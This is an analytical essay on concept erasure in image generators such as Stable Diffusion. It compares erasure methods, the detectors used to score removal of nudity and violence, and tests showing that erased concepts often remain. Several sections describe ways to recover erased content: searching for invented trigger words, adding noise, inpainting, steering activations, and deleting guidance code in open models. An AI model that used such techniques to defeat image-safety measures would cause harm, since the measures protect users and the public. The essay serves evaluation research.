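Some methods try to do what the example does. SELECT had some success redirecting "cat" to "dog". *SuMa* (2025) maps the part of the representation that captures a narrow concept onto a nearby one, for example turning garbage trucks into semi-trailer trucks, and reports complete removal without loss of utility. Li's *AEGIS* also reports improving on the trade-off between robustness and retention, by removing the part of each retention update that works against the erasure. Both papers rely on measures of overall image quality and fit to the prompt, which could easily miss damage to a few neighboring concepts, and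 Wang and colleagues tested neither method.

However, existing methods do tend to affect related concepts. All six methods the paper tested for erasing "horse" moved the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer further than those for castles and cars. One of them, TRUST, which retrains only the neurons most associated with the target, moved horse activations by 15.8 on average, those for the three related animals by 8.8, and those for castles and cars by 3.1. So the missing assumption may be approximately true of the edits people currently make, even if it isn't true of all possible edits.

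The bound also concerns how far activations move inside the network, not how much worse the pictures get. L limits how much a picture can change when its activation moves a given distance, but an activation can move a long way without making the picture worse. Erasing "dog" with ESD moved the activations of dog's neighbors by 235, nearly as far as the 257 with STEREO, a much more aggressive method. Yet the model edited with ESD kept 93.5% of its ability to draw those neighbors, while the one edited with STEREO kept 1.8%.

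### Thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. CLIP assigned each picture one of the 65 labels. Erasure is the share of pictures that got a label other than the target when the prompt named it. Indirect recovery is the share labeled as the target when the prompt referred to it only indirectly. Neighbor preservation is how often neighbors got their own label, relative to the original model's rate.

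These are the averages for six of the methods, in percent:

| Method | Erasure | Indirect recovery | Neighbor preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

None of the thirteen averaged above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbor preservation. TRUST came closest, with 94.2% and 76.4%.

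*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to resist people who deliberately try to bring a concept back. The first stage erases the concept, trains a new word vector until the edited model draws the concept again, and repeats the process with that vector added to the list of things to erase. This badly damages the model's other pictures, so the second stage returns to the original model and erases once, steering away from the vectors found in the first stage and toward anchor prompts. To erase parachutes, for example, it steers away from "parachute" and toward "parachute in the sky", which leaves the sky. Srivatsan and colleagues found only small changes in overall image quality, but losing donkeys would hardly change that measure.

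*Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEOT to solve a different problem, which is that Stable Diffusion often draws glasses when someone asks for "a man without glasses". Deleting the vector for "glasses" doesn't fix this, because the text encoder pads every prompt to a fixed length and the padding vectors also carry information about the prompt. SEOT therefore collects the unwanted word's vector and the padding vectors in a matrix, breaks the matrix into independent patterns, and multiplies the strength σ of each pattern by e^(−σ). This shrinks a pattern of strength 5 to 0.03, but one of strength 0.1 only to 0.09, so the dominant patterns, which Li and colleagues take to carry the unwanted word, nearly vanish. SEOT then adjusts the prompt's vectors further while the model generates the image.

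This procedure doesn't change the model's weights, which probably helps preserve neighboring concepts. But it starts from an unwanted word in the prompt, and "a jockey at the racetrack" doesn't contain one. That may explain much of SEOT's 24.5% indirect recovery rate, which is still less than half the original model's.

The results for STEREO and SEOT exaggerate the trade-off. SLD, which applies negative guidance during generation, erased almost as much as STEREO when prompts named the target and let less of the target through when they didn't. It also preserved more than three times as much of the neighbors. Thorough erasure therefore doesn't require most of the damage that STEREO does. After STEREO erased "horse", even unrelated things such as cacti and jellyfish fell to 27% of their original score.

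If the theorem explains the damage, erasing targets with a higher κ should cause more of it. STEREO's neighbor preservation does fall at every step as κ rises, from 32.0% for castle to 1.8% for dog. The paper's abstract mentions this pattern only for STEREO, but AdvUnlearn's scores also fall at every step, from 83% to 63%. ESD doesn't follow the pattern, since its best score is 93.5% for dog, the target with the highest κ. On five additional targets, preservation averaged over four methods fell from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83), a small drop for a large difference in κ.

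The agreement with the bound looks more impressive in the activations, but it may be a coincidence, because the theorem is about a single layer and the distances come from a later layer than the values of κ. STEREO moved the neighbors of horse 3.1 times as far as the neighbors of castle, close to the factor of three in the bound. If STEREO operates right at the bound, each target gives a value of L, and with the earlier layer's κ the five values differ by only 7.8%. With κ from the same layer as the distances (0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat), L instead ranges from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle.

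Part of the pattern reappeared in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, where Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, on three targets. As expected, neighbor preservation fell as κ rose, from 90.9% for cat (κ = 0.65) to 85.0% for castle (0.72) and 77.1% for dog (0.92). Castle's κ was only 0.27 in the smaller model, so a concept that is easy to isolate in one model may not be in another.

The researchers couldn't test the role of κ in FLUX, an image generator with a different architecture, because the closest equivalent was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots. But erasure damaged neighboring concepts more in FLUX than in the older models. ESD cut neighbor preservation to between 35.6% and 40.5% for dog, cat and castle, with castle hardly better than dog, while unrelated concepts kept at least 95%.

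### Is a mare a neighbor of a horse?

"Mare" alone covers 78% of the horse activations, nearly all of horse's 0.81. But a developer who erases horses presumably wants mares, stallions, ponies and foals gone too, since they are all horses. Similarly, all five of dog's neighbors (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are dogs. STEREO's 1.8% on dog, the worst damage in the study, means that the model could no longer generate puppies and labradors after STEREO erased dogs.

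EraseBench lists kittens, puppies, beagles, grizzlies and polar bears as things that erasure should remove, but Wang and colleagues count all five as neighbors to preserve. The many kittens that AdvUnlearn left behind in EraseBench would therefore count as a success in their tests. In both benchmarks, donkeys and mules should survive the erasure of horses. Wang and colleagues' tests are also inconsistent, because SAFREE, one of the thirteen methods, needs a list of terms to steer away from, and the researchers put the target's sub-breeds on it.

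The yes-or-no oracle hides the problem because its labels determine whether losing mares counts as damage. If it classifies mares as horses, ε-robust erasure requires removing mares too, because the definition covers every prompt, including "mare". If it treats the two as mutually exclusive, a model that draws a mare when asked for a horse has successfully erased horses. The CLIP classifier works this way, since it gives each picture exactly one label and has separate labels for "horse" and "mare".

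Borderline cases weaken the theorem's lower bound but don't remove it. If a judge would call a picture a horse only half the time, the required movement for its prompt falls from (1 − ε) / L to (0.5 − ε) / L.

Wang and colleagues don't give a κ for horse that excludes the subtypes, but their figures bound it. Donkeys cover 41% of the horse activations, zebras 30% and mules 22%. Together the three cover at least 41%, if zebras and mules add nothing new, and at most 81%, the share that all seven neighbors cover. So if the theorem's assumptions hold, its lower bound on the damage from erasing horses is still between 1.5 and 3 times castle's.

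In practice, erasure also damages neighboring concepts that should survive. STEREO averaged 27.6% on the five neighbors of cat (kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah). Even if it scored 0% on kitten, its average on the other four was at most 34.5%.

Whether they suffer *more* when κ is higher is much less clear. Suppose that STEREO removes every subtype and keeps 34% of every real neighbor, regardless of overlap:

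| Target | κ | Real neighbors | Preservation on this rule | STEREO's actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 6 of 6 | 34% | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 4 of 5 | 27% | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 3 of 7 | 15% | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 2 of 5 | 14% | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1.8% |

The rule reproduces STEREO's steady decline without using κ. The fit is weak evidence, because the 34% comes from these same results and the count for bear follows EraseBench in treating pandas as neighbors. The rule also fails for snake, fish, tree and car, where every neighbor is a subtype but STEREO still preserved between 16% and 27% of them. But on the five main targets, κ rises with the share of neighbors that are really members of the target, so those results don't distinguish the effect of overlap from successful erasure.

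Dog has no neighbors left to measure once its subtypes are excluded. The candidates included foxes, coyotes, jackals and hyenas, but none were close enough to dogs to qualify. Dog, which has the highest κ of the main five concepts, may therefore be one of the easier ones to remove cleanly.

A concept like violence could produce the same illusion. It would probably have a high κ because it overlaps heavily with gunfights and riots, but anyone erasing violence would want to remove those too. The useful measurement would be its overlap with things worth keeping, such as boxing matches and operating rooms. Wang and colleagues didn't measure this because they tested only objects and left harmful content for later.

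## Removing nudity and violence from an image generator

No expert can settle what counts as nudity or violence the way a zoologist can settle whether a mule is a horse. Nudity has no clear boundary with swimwear, sculpture or medical illustration, and violence includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which may have no visible feature in common.

American courts faced the same problem with obscenity. In Jacobellis v. Ohio (1964), the Supreme Court overturned a theater manager's conviction for showing the French film The Lovers. Justice Potter Stewart thought that states could ban only hard-core pornography, admitted that he might never manage to define it, and wrote, "I know it when I see it." In Miller v. California (1973), the Court adopted a three-part test. A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex,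 if it shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct specified by state law, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. As in a classical definition, each condition is necessary and the three together are sufficient. But the Court still left it mainly to juries to judge what is patently offensive. In 1974 it overruled a Georgia jury that had convicted a man for showing the Hollywood film Carnal Knowledge.

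Researchers who erase nudity and violence have mostly followed Stewart in relying on recognition instead of a definition. They use a trained classifier to recognize such images, and they choose the threshold at which an image counts as containing nudity or violence.

### A classifier in place of a definition

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built a test that much of this work uses. The test, called "inappropriate image prompts" or I2P, consists of 4,703 prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. To find the violent prompts, they searched Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, for "violence", "violence acts", "suffering" and "humiliation", and took the prompts behind the top 250 results of each search. A prompt therefore counts as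 violent in this test if its picture was among those results.

Few of these prompts contain offensive words. A standard toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of them toxic, yet Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, the prompt "Japanese body" produced nude pictures more than 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. Blocking a list of words would therefore fail to prevent most of these pictures, so researchers judge the pictures instead, usually with two detectors, Q16 and NudeNet.

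Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, on top of CLIP. It is named after the sixteenth question in a questionnaire for dataset creators, which asks about content that might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. The training examples came from 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated for morality on a scale from 1 to 5. The 962 images with an average below 2.5 served as inappropriate examples, and the 712 with an average above 3.5 served as counterexamples. Training adjusted two vectors, one for each group, so that images lay closer to their own group's vector than to the other. Q16 gives a new image the label of the closer vector, so it is a prototype rule with one prototype for everything inappropriate.

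Q16 correctly classified 96.3% of the held-out test images. Both training and testing left out the 1,267 images with middling ratings, which made up 43% of the collection. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students wavered on the same sort of item.

The cutoff is also a choice. The researchers lowered it from 2.5 to 1.5 to search ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so that only the worst-rated images served as inappropriate examples. Q16 still flagged 40,501 of about 1.3 million pictures. The most common were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and there were hundreds of ticks and spiders. A developer erasing violence probably doesn't want to remove spiders, even though they might well cause anxiety. Q16 also caught a picture labeled "screwdriver" that showed a person murdered with one.

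Q16's training images include little explicit nudity, so Schramowski, Brack and colleagues added NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. Its users choose which parts count and the minimum confidence score for a detection. Schramowski and Brack's team counted only genitals. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong and colleagues, 2024) counts eight kinds of body part, including feet, bellies and armpits, and sets the minimum score at 0.6. *TRCE* (2025) uses 0.45, a lower minimum that flags more images.

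These choices can change which method looks best. Gong and colleagues found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures for I2P, but 342 of them were feet, bellies or armpits. On the full count, UCE left 186 parts and SLD, which applies negative guidance, left 354. When only genitals are counted, SLD did better, leaving 8 to UCE's 14. The genital counts are small, but a developer still has to decide which body parts count as nudity before saying which method removes more of it.

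### Where the detectors go wrong

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested both detectors on about 10,000 hand-labeled pictures. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's flagged pictures that are unsafe with the share of unsafe pictures it flags. Q16 scored 0.648 on violence, and NudeNet scored 0.624 on sexual pictures. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.65 means that about a third of the flagged pictures are harmless and that the detector misses about a third of the unsafe ones.

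The scores fell to 0.612 and 0.596 on AI-generated pictures, the kind that matters here. Style seems to be part of the reason. When Qu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to turn violent and sexual photographs into oil paintings, detection generally got worse as the style got stronger. An erasure method that replaced photographs of riots with paintings of riots could therefore improve its score without removing any violence.

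People don't always agree about these pictures either. Two of the researchers labeled each picture, and a third labeled the ones they disagreed on. Agreement between the first two labels was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Different detectors can also produce very different scores for the same model. On the hate prompts, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues' pair of detectors flagged 40% of the original Stable Diffusion's pictures, while Gong and colleagues, using a fine-tuned version of Q16, flagged 21.2%. On the sexual prompts, the pair flagged 35% and the fine-tuned Q16 flagged 54.5%. Reported scores can differ even for the same detector on the same benchmark. *KidsNanny* (2026) reports an F1 of 76.68% for Google's ShieldGemma-2 on UnsafeBench's sexual images, although ShieldGemma-2's developers had reported 64.2%. Differences in the threshold, the wording of the instructions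 or the choice of images might explain the gap.

Q16 also labels each picture only as inappropriate or not. The seven categories describe the prompts, so a score of 10% on violence means that Q16 flagged 10% of the pictures from violent prompts, for whatever reason. A nude picture from one of those prompts would count as a failure to erase violence.

### Sixteen prototypes

Cai and colleagues think earlier methods miss gunfights and riots because they treat violence as a single direction. Their method finds several directions for each concept:

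1. They use templates to write 400 prompts containing the concept, and a twin of each prompt without it. In one pair, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing", while the dressing room and the soft light stay the same.
2. Stable Diffusion draws four pictures for each prompt and four for its twin, using the same random seeds for both.
3. CLIP turns every picture into a vector. The program subtracts each of the four twin vectors from each of the four originals, which gives 16 differences per pair and 6,400 per concept.
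4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the differences into 16 clusters. It assigns each difference to the nearest of 16 centers, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats. The final centers are the image prototypes.
5. Stable Diffusion takes text as input, so each image prototype needs a counterpart in text. Training adjusts a string of invented word vectors for 2,000 steps, to bring CLIP's encoding of the string as close as possible to the direction of the image prototype.
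6. When someone enters a prompt, the program finds the text prototype most similar to it. If the similarity passes a threshold, the program steers the picture away from that prototype. Otherwise it draws the picture normally.

The subtraction in step 3 is meant to cancel the setting. If a vector for a gunfight in a street is roughly "street" plus "gunfight", subtracting the vector for the same street without the gunfight leaves "gunfight". Step 6 steers with negative guidance, using the nearest text prototype as the unwanted description.

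Someone has to write prompts with and without violence, and those prompts determine what the method will treat as violent, even though nobody has to list the attributes of violence.

A simple calculation shows why one direction might not be enough. Suppose a concept comes in n equally common kinds whose directions are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between each direction and their average is then 1/√n. This is 0.71 for two kinds but only 0.25 for sixteen, so with sixteen kinds, steering away from the average would do little to remove any particular one.

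### Half a percentage point

Cai and colleagues compared their method with several others on the I2P prompts. RECE, by Gong and colleagues, repeats UCE's edit on new vectors that still make the edited model draw the concept. TRCE uses a language model to list 20 synonyms for the concept, puts them into 15 sentence templates, and edits cross-attention so that these prompts lead to a safe opposite, such as "a person wearing clothes". It then fine-tunes the early steps of image generation.

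These are the percentages of pictures that Q16 flagged:

| Prompts | Original | ESD | RECE | TRCE | 16 prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Harassment | 19.7 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Illegal activity | 19.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Self-harm | 35.5 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Sexual | 54.5 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Shocking | 42.1 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
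| Violence | 40.1 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Overall | 35.6 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Cai and colleagues' table swaps two of ESD's figures. It lists 16.7% for illegal activity and 6.3% for violence, but Gong and colleagues, who published these figures first, have them the other way around, as does *TRCE*. The corrected figures fit Cai and colleagues' argument better. On these figures, ESD cut flagged pictures by 83% for hate but by only 58% for violence, the smallest cut among the seven categories.

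Violence may be harder to remove because it is broader, though hate doesn't seem obviously narrower. The hate prompts came from one search term, while the other categories had four each, so the test may cover less of hate than of violence. Q16 is especially poor at recognizing hate in AI-generated pictures, with an F1 of 0.336, so some of the hateful content ESD left behind may have gone unnoticed.

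The prototype method's overall lead over TRCE is half a percentage point. If each method generated one image per prompt, that is about 24 images out of 4,703, or roughly one standard error. Weighting the seven categories equally reduces the lead to a quarter of a point. TRCE did better on illegal activity and shocking images. On violence, the concept Cai and colleagues use to illustrate what TRCE misses, the two methods differed by 0.4 points.

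The lead also depends on who ran the test. *TRCE* reports 2.0% overall and 3.0% on violence for its own method, below the 5.2% and 5.8% that Cai and colleagues report for theirs.

Errors by the detector could easily be larger than the difference. If v is the true share of inappropriate pictures, h is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless pictures that it flags by mistake, the flagged share is

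q = h · v + f · (1 − v)

If h is 70% and f is 5%, TRCE's flagged rate of 5.7% means that 1.1% of its pictures are really inappropriate, and the prototype method's rate of 5.2% means that 0.3% are. If f is 1% instead, the true shares are 6.8% and 6.1%. The same half-point difference in flagged rates could therefore be a big improvement or hardly any. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues estimated that their own pair of detectors flagged about 9% of harmless pictures, which is more than the total share flagged for either method here. Q16 must have flagged harmless pictures less often in the later tests, but nobody measured how much less.

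Ruining the model can also produce a low score, since a model that drew only fog would score zero. In *TRCE*'s tests, MACE lowered the overall rate to 5.8%, but the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 30.97 to 21.66.

Another problem is that almost every part of the test relies on CLIP. Lexica's search uses CLIP to match pictures to search terms, so CLIP helped choose the prompts. The prototypes are directions in CLIP's space, and the Q16 detector compares pictures with two vectors in the same space. If CLIP doesn't associate some kind of scene with violence, the prompts, the prototypes and the detector could all miss it. Having people judge a sample of the pictures would be a more independent check.

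The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so even with a perfect score here, it would only be suppressing the concept. Gong and colleagues point out that anyone with an open model can bypass SLD by deleting the guidance code. They can bypass prototypes the same way. This matters less to a company that runs the model on its own computers.

### Do broad concepts need several prototypes?

Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes for each of the harmful concepts, two for characters such as Snoopy and one for artistic styles. For "sexual" and "shocking", they also tried other numbers from 1 to 128, doubling each time. As the number rose to 16, detectors flagged fewer pictures, but they also matched their prompts less well. With 32 or more, the match improved again while the share of pictures flagged stayed fairly low. They conclude that about 16 is the best compromise, although their own description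 of the results suggests that 32 might be better.

So more prototypes helped with two broad concepts, at least up to a point. The experiment doesn't show that narrow concepts need fewer, because they didn't vary the number for characters or styles. With its single prototype, the method changed pictures in the erased styles less than four of its five rivals did, so a style might benefit from more than one as well. (It also changed other styles the least, which counts in its favor.)

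The threshold might also explain the improvement. The program does nothing unless the prompt is similar enough to some prototype. A single prototype is an average that is probably not very similar to any particular prompt, so the erasure may often fail to switch on. To rule this out, someone could apply the guidance to every prompt, whatever the number of prototypes.

It is also unclear whether the clusters are real. K-means returns 16 clusters when set to 16, even if the data has no natural groups. Cai and colleagues looked up the words closest to each prototype and sorted the 16 prototypes for "sexual" into five groups, including four prototypes for female nudity and three for lingerie and swimwear. Five of the 16 for "illegal activity" are about graffiti and other vandalism. If these concepts have only four or five main kinds, it is puzzling that erasure became substantially more effective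 only at 16 clusters.

The best evidence that a single center misses some cases comes from nudity. Gong and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw 60 pictures from the prompt "nudity", and NudeNet found 89 female body parts and one male body part. The model's typical nude is evidently a woman. On the I2P prompts, five of the six erasure methods they tested worked better on women than on men. ESD removed 93% of the exposed female parts and 77% of the male ones, and UCE removed 82% and 52%. The prototype account predicts this pattern, in which erasure removes typical cases first and others survive. Two of the 16 prototypes for "sexual" are about men, with closest words such as "shirtless", "wrestlers" and "bearded", so the prototype method might do better on male nudity, but Cai and colleagues don't report results for men and women separately.

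But covering the different kinds of violence doesn't require prototypes. TRCE does it with a list of synonyms, and its results are about as good by either paper's figures. A useful comparison would replace the 16 learned prototypes with 16 ordinary phrases, such as "gunfight" and "riot", and keep the rest of the method the same. If the phrases worked equally well, the benefit would come from covering more kinds of violence, and the clustering would add little.

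Breadth doesn't explain every difficulty either. Xie and colleagues note that an early method struggled with both "freedom" and "church". ESD left most churches in place, and Gong and colleagues needed stronger settings to erase churches and garbage trucks. Churches vary a lot, from cathedrals to wooden chapels, so they might count as a broad concept, but garbage trucks mostly look alike.

### What the prototypes contain

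The twelve prototypes that Cai and colleagues list for violence apparently cover bars and contact sports such as boxing, although nobody decided to include them. Only one prototype is mainly about blood and gore. Several are about riots, protests and sieges, and others are about police and criminals. One has "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "kickoff" among its closest words, another has "muaythai", and a third has "bartender" and "waitress".

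The prototypes for other concepts have stranger associations. The words closest to one "shocking" prototype include "nigerians" and "blackhistorymonth", and three of the "hate" prototypes are close to "usair" and other words for American teams and patriotism. The similarities are low, mostly below 0.2, so these words are only a rough guide to what a prototype does. Still, if a request for a Black History Month poster passed the threshold, the program could steer the picture away from that subject.

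The subtraction in step 3 should have removed bars and stadiums along with the rest of the setting. Perhaps the twins changed more than just the violence, or perhaps Stable Diffusion tends to put fights in bars even when the prompt doesn't mention one. Cai and colleagues measured overall image quality but didn't check whether the edited system could still draw a rugby match or a bartender.

### Prototypes or exemplars?

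Using sixteen clusters is a middle ground between storing one summary per concept and storing every instance, like psychological models that allow several prototypes per category. With one cluster, the method would steer every matching prompt away from the same average. With 6,400, each difference would be its own cluster, and the method would steer away from the stored example closest to the prompt.

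With 16 prototypes, the method is much closer to a prototype theory than to an exemplar theory. Each center averages about 400 differences, and any one picture contributes only four of them, so deleting a picture would hardly move the center. Even with 128 prototypes, each center would average 50 differences. The method also uses only the closest center, while the exemplar theories of Medin and Schaffer and of Nosofsky add up the similarities to everything in memory. "Several prototypes" therefore describes the erasure method better than "coarse exemplars" does, though the image generator itself may store violence in some other way.

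The two accounts predict different failures. Suppose three of the 400 prompts are about poisoning. A method that kept every example could steer away from those three when someone asked for a poisoning. K-means would probably merge them into a larger cluster, where gunfights or bar scenes would outnumber them, and the generator might still draw the poisoning. Cai and colleagues could test this by checking whether their method more often misses kinds of violence that were rare in the 400 prompts.

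## Testing whether an erased concept is still in the model

A low detector score may mean that the concept was suppressed, not removed. Suppose a developer erases "church", asks for a church and gets a picture of a field. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* points out that an image generator also draws something coherent when given a random string such as "asdf hjasfk". The field could therefore mean either that the model can no longer draw churches or that the word "church" now has about as much effect as the random string.

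### Steering away, or making it unlikely everywhere

The paper calls these two possibilities destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance. Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer. The probability that a model draws a picture x for a prompt c is

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the model draws picture x without a prompt, and P(c | x) is the model's estimate of how well prompt c fits that picture. Avoidance changes the second factor, so the word "church" no longer steers the model toward drawing churches. If one in 500 unprompted pictures had a church in it before, about one in 500 still does. Destruction lowers P(x) for pictures of churches, which makes them unlikely whatever the prompt. Destruction might therefore remove a concept that avoidance can only suppress.

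The preprint of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* described destruction as reducing the likelihood of generating the concept. The final version, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, specifies the *unconditional* likelihood, P(x), and adds that reducing it may remove the concept entirely. This is an improvement because the earlier description also fit avoidance, which makes the model less likely to generate a church when prompted for one.

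The researchers erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, including churches, chainsaws, garbage trucks and the tench, a freshwater fish. The three styles are Van Gogh's, Picasso's and Andy Warhol's. Five of the seven methods are UCE, the two versions of ESD, RECE and STEREO. The sixth, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise added to them. The seventh, the task-vector method, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, records how the weights changed, and moves the original weights the opposite way. Both gradient ascent and the task-vector method start from a few hundred pictures and need no definition of the concept.

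These percentages are the preprint's averages for the ten objects. An image classifier was used to check whether each picture showed the object, and it recognized the object in about 78% of the original model's pictures.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched-for input | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
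| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts. The second column shows how often each edited model draws the object after a program has searched for an invented word that makes it do so. UCE's rate rises from 4.4% to 71.2%, not far below the original model's. Gradient ascent stays at 0.6%, but it cuts recognition of unrelated concepts to 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. The search recovered the target at least 31.8% of the time for the four methods that kept recognition of unrelated concepts above 70%, and at most 6.3% of the time for the other three.

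Gradient ascent's 0.6% comes from only one kind of search, though. Another kind, which looks for misleading prompts, recovered the object 6.5% of the time after gradient ascent. After RECE, this second search recovered the object only 7.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the first. A developer who ran only one of these searches could easily rank the erasure methods wrongly.

The noise test adds randomness at every drawing step and keeps the best of several attempts. It uses the ordinary prompt, so the recovered pictures can't come from a cleverly chosen input. Much of the effect seems to occur without the extra noise. With UCE, two standard drawing procedures that involve some randomness produced the object 17% to 18% of the time. The figure of 4.4% apparently depends on the choice of drawing procedure, which many users would change for unrelated reasons.

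Another test is to examine what the model generates in place of the erased concept. If the prompt still guides the model toward churches but churches have become unlikely, the model should consistently produce the same likely substitute, something similar to a church. If the prompt no longer guides the model, the substitutes should vary as much as images generated without a prompt. As expected, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to give consistent substitutes, while both versions of ESD gave varied ones. The pattern isn't conclusive, because a method that redirected "church" to a single anchor such as "barn" would also give a consistent substitute without destroying anything.

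*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* concludes, on the page for its final version, that most existing methods rely on avoidance. That seems right for UCE and ESD. STEREO is harder to place because it resists the search and noise tests but still draws the erased object 21.2% of the time when it only has to complete a picture.

### Tests that supply part of the picture

For the "finishing a picture" column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. After 10 steps a picture is still mostly noise but may already have a rough layout, such as a tall pale shape against a darker sky. The obvious objection is that the original model has already done the important part.

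The results partly answer this. With the same sort of head start, the model edited with gradient ascent produced the object 3.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the model edited with UCE, so the head start isn't enough on its own to produce the object. General damage to the gradient ascent model explains only part of the gap. That model draws unrelated concepts about 70% as often as the UCE model, and a proportional drop from 62.1% would still leave about 43%.

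The other test of this type, inpainting, is less convincing. The researchers cut a square out of the middle of a picture of the object and had the edited model fill the hole. For every erasure method, the classifier recognized the object in between 61.7% and 69.1% of the results. But the hole covers only 19% of the picture, so most of what the classifier scored was the untouched picture of a church. The CLIP similarity between the filled hole alone and the concept's name is more useful. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task-vector method, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO.

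The researchers argue that a model with no knowledge of a concept shouldn't be able to fill the hole in an image correctly, and they show the task-vector model completing a recognizable *Starry Night*. This test of erasure seems too strict, because someone who had never heard of Van Gogh could continue the swirls inward from the edges of the hole.

The final version adds a test in which a small classifier, trained to recognize the concept in unfinished pictures, steers each drawing step toward it. The researchers report that this test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted the other tests. Some of the information again comes from outside the model, since the classifier has learned what the concept looks like.

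### Adding activations from the original model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) change the model's activations rather than the prompt, the weights or the unfinished picture. Their test, SAE-Audit, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

They compare prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, and find the features that respond to the cat. They pick 30 of these that respond more weakly in the edited model and combine them into one direction, weighting each feature by its strength in the original model. They then add this direction to the edited model's activations as it generates an image, using the same direction for every scene. As a control, they give the same strengths to other features chosen at random.

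The experiment covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough successfully erased pictures to test. The table gives the lowest and highest shares, across methods, of pictures in which a detector found the concept. Without the added direction, the share was zero.

| Concept | Original model (%) | With the added direction (%) | With a random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
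| Bicycle | 100 | 81–100 | 0–44 |
| Cat | 100 | 10–81 | 0–6 |
| Nudity | 91 | 48–77 | 0–6 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 0–25 | 0–3 |
| Seurat's style | 84 | 55–94 | 0–14 |
| Van Gogh's style | 68 | 0–15 | 0 |
| Monet's style | 47 | 0 | 0 |

The erased concept came back in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, and in 14 of the 39 involving styles, characters and logos. The paper's criterion for a concept coming back mainly requires a lead of 20 points over the random direction.

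These rates are probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran each combination twice, using a different rule each time to choose where to intervene, and reported the better result. One rule gave 22 recoveries out of 67, the other gave 37, and counting a recovery under either rule gave 40. They call these results exploratory and also ran a fresh test, fixing every choice before they generated new scenes. For cats erased with UCE, the main table reports 76%, but in the fresh test the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with none of 48 for the random direction. The remaining effect is much smaller and falls short of the paper's own 20-point margin.

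The zero result for Monet is also weaker evidence of removal than it looks. The detector recognized Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's pictures, so it would miss many successful recoveries. When the researchers added the whole average difference between the paired prompts, instead of 30 selected features, the brushwork of Monet, Van Gogh and Kirchner returned in some of the edited models. Perhaps a style is spread thinly over many features, while a bicycle is concentrated in a few.

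### Revealed, or put back?

The added direction comes from the original model, so it might reintroduce the concept. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, having found that the direction can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. They leave open how much of the concept the edited model had kept.

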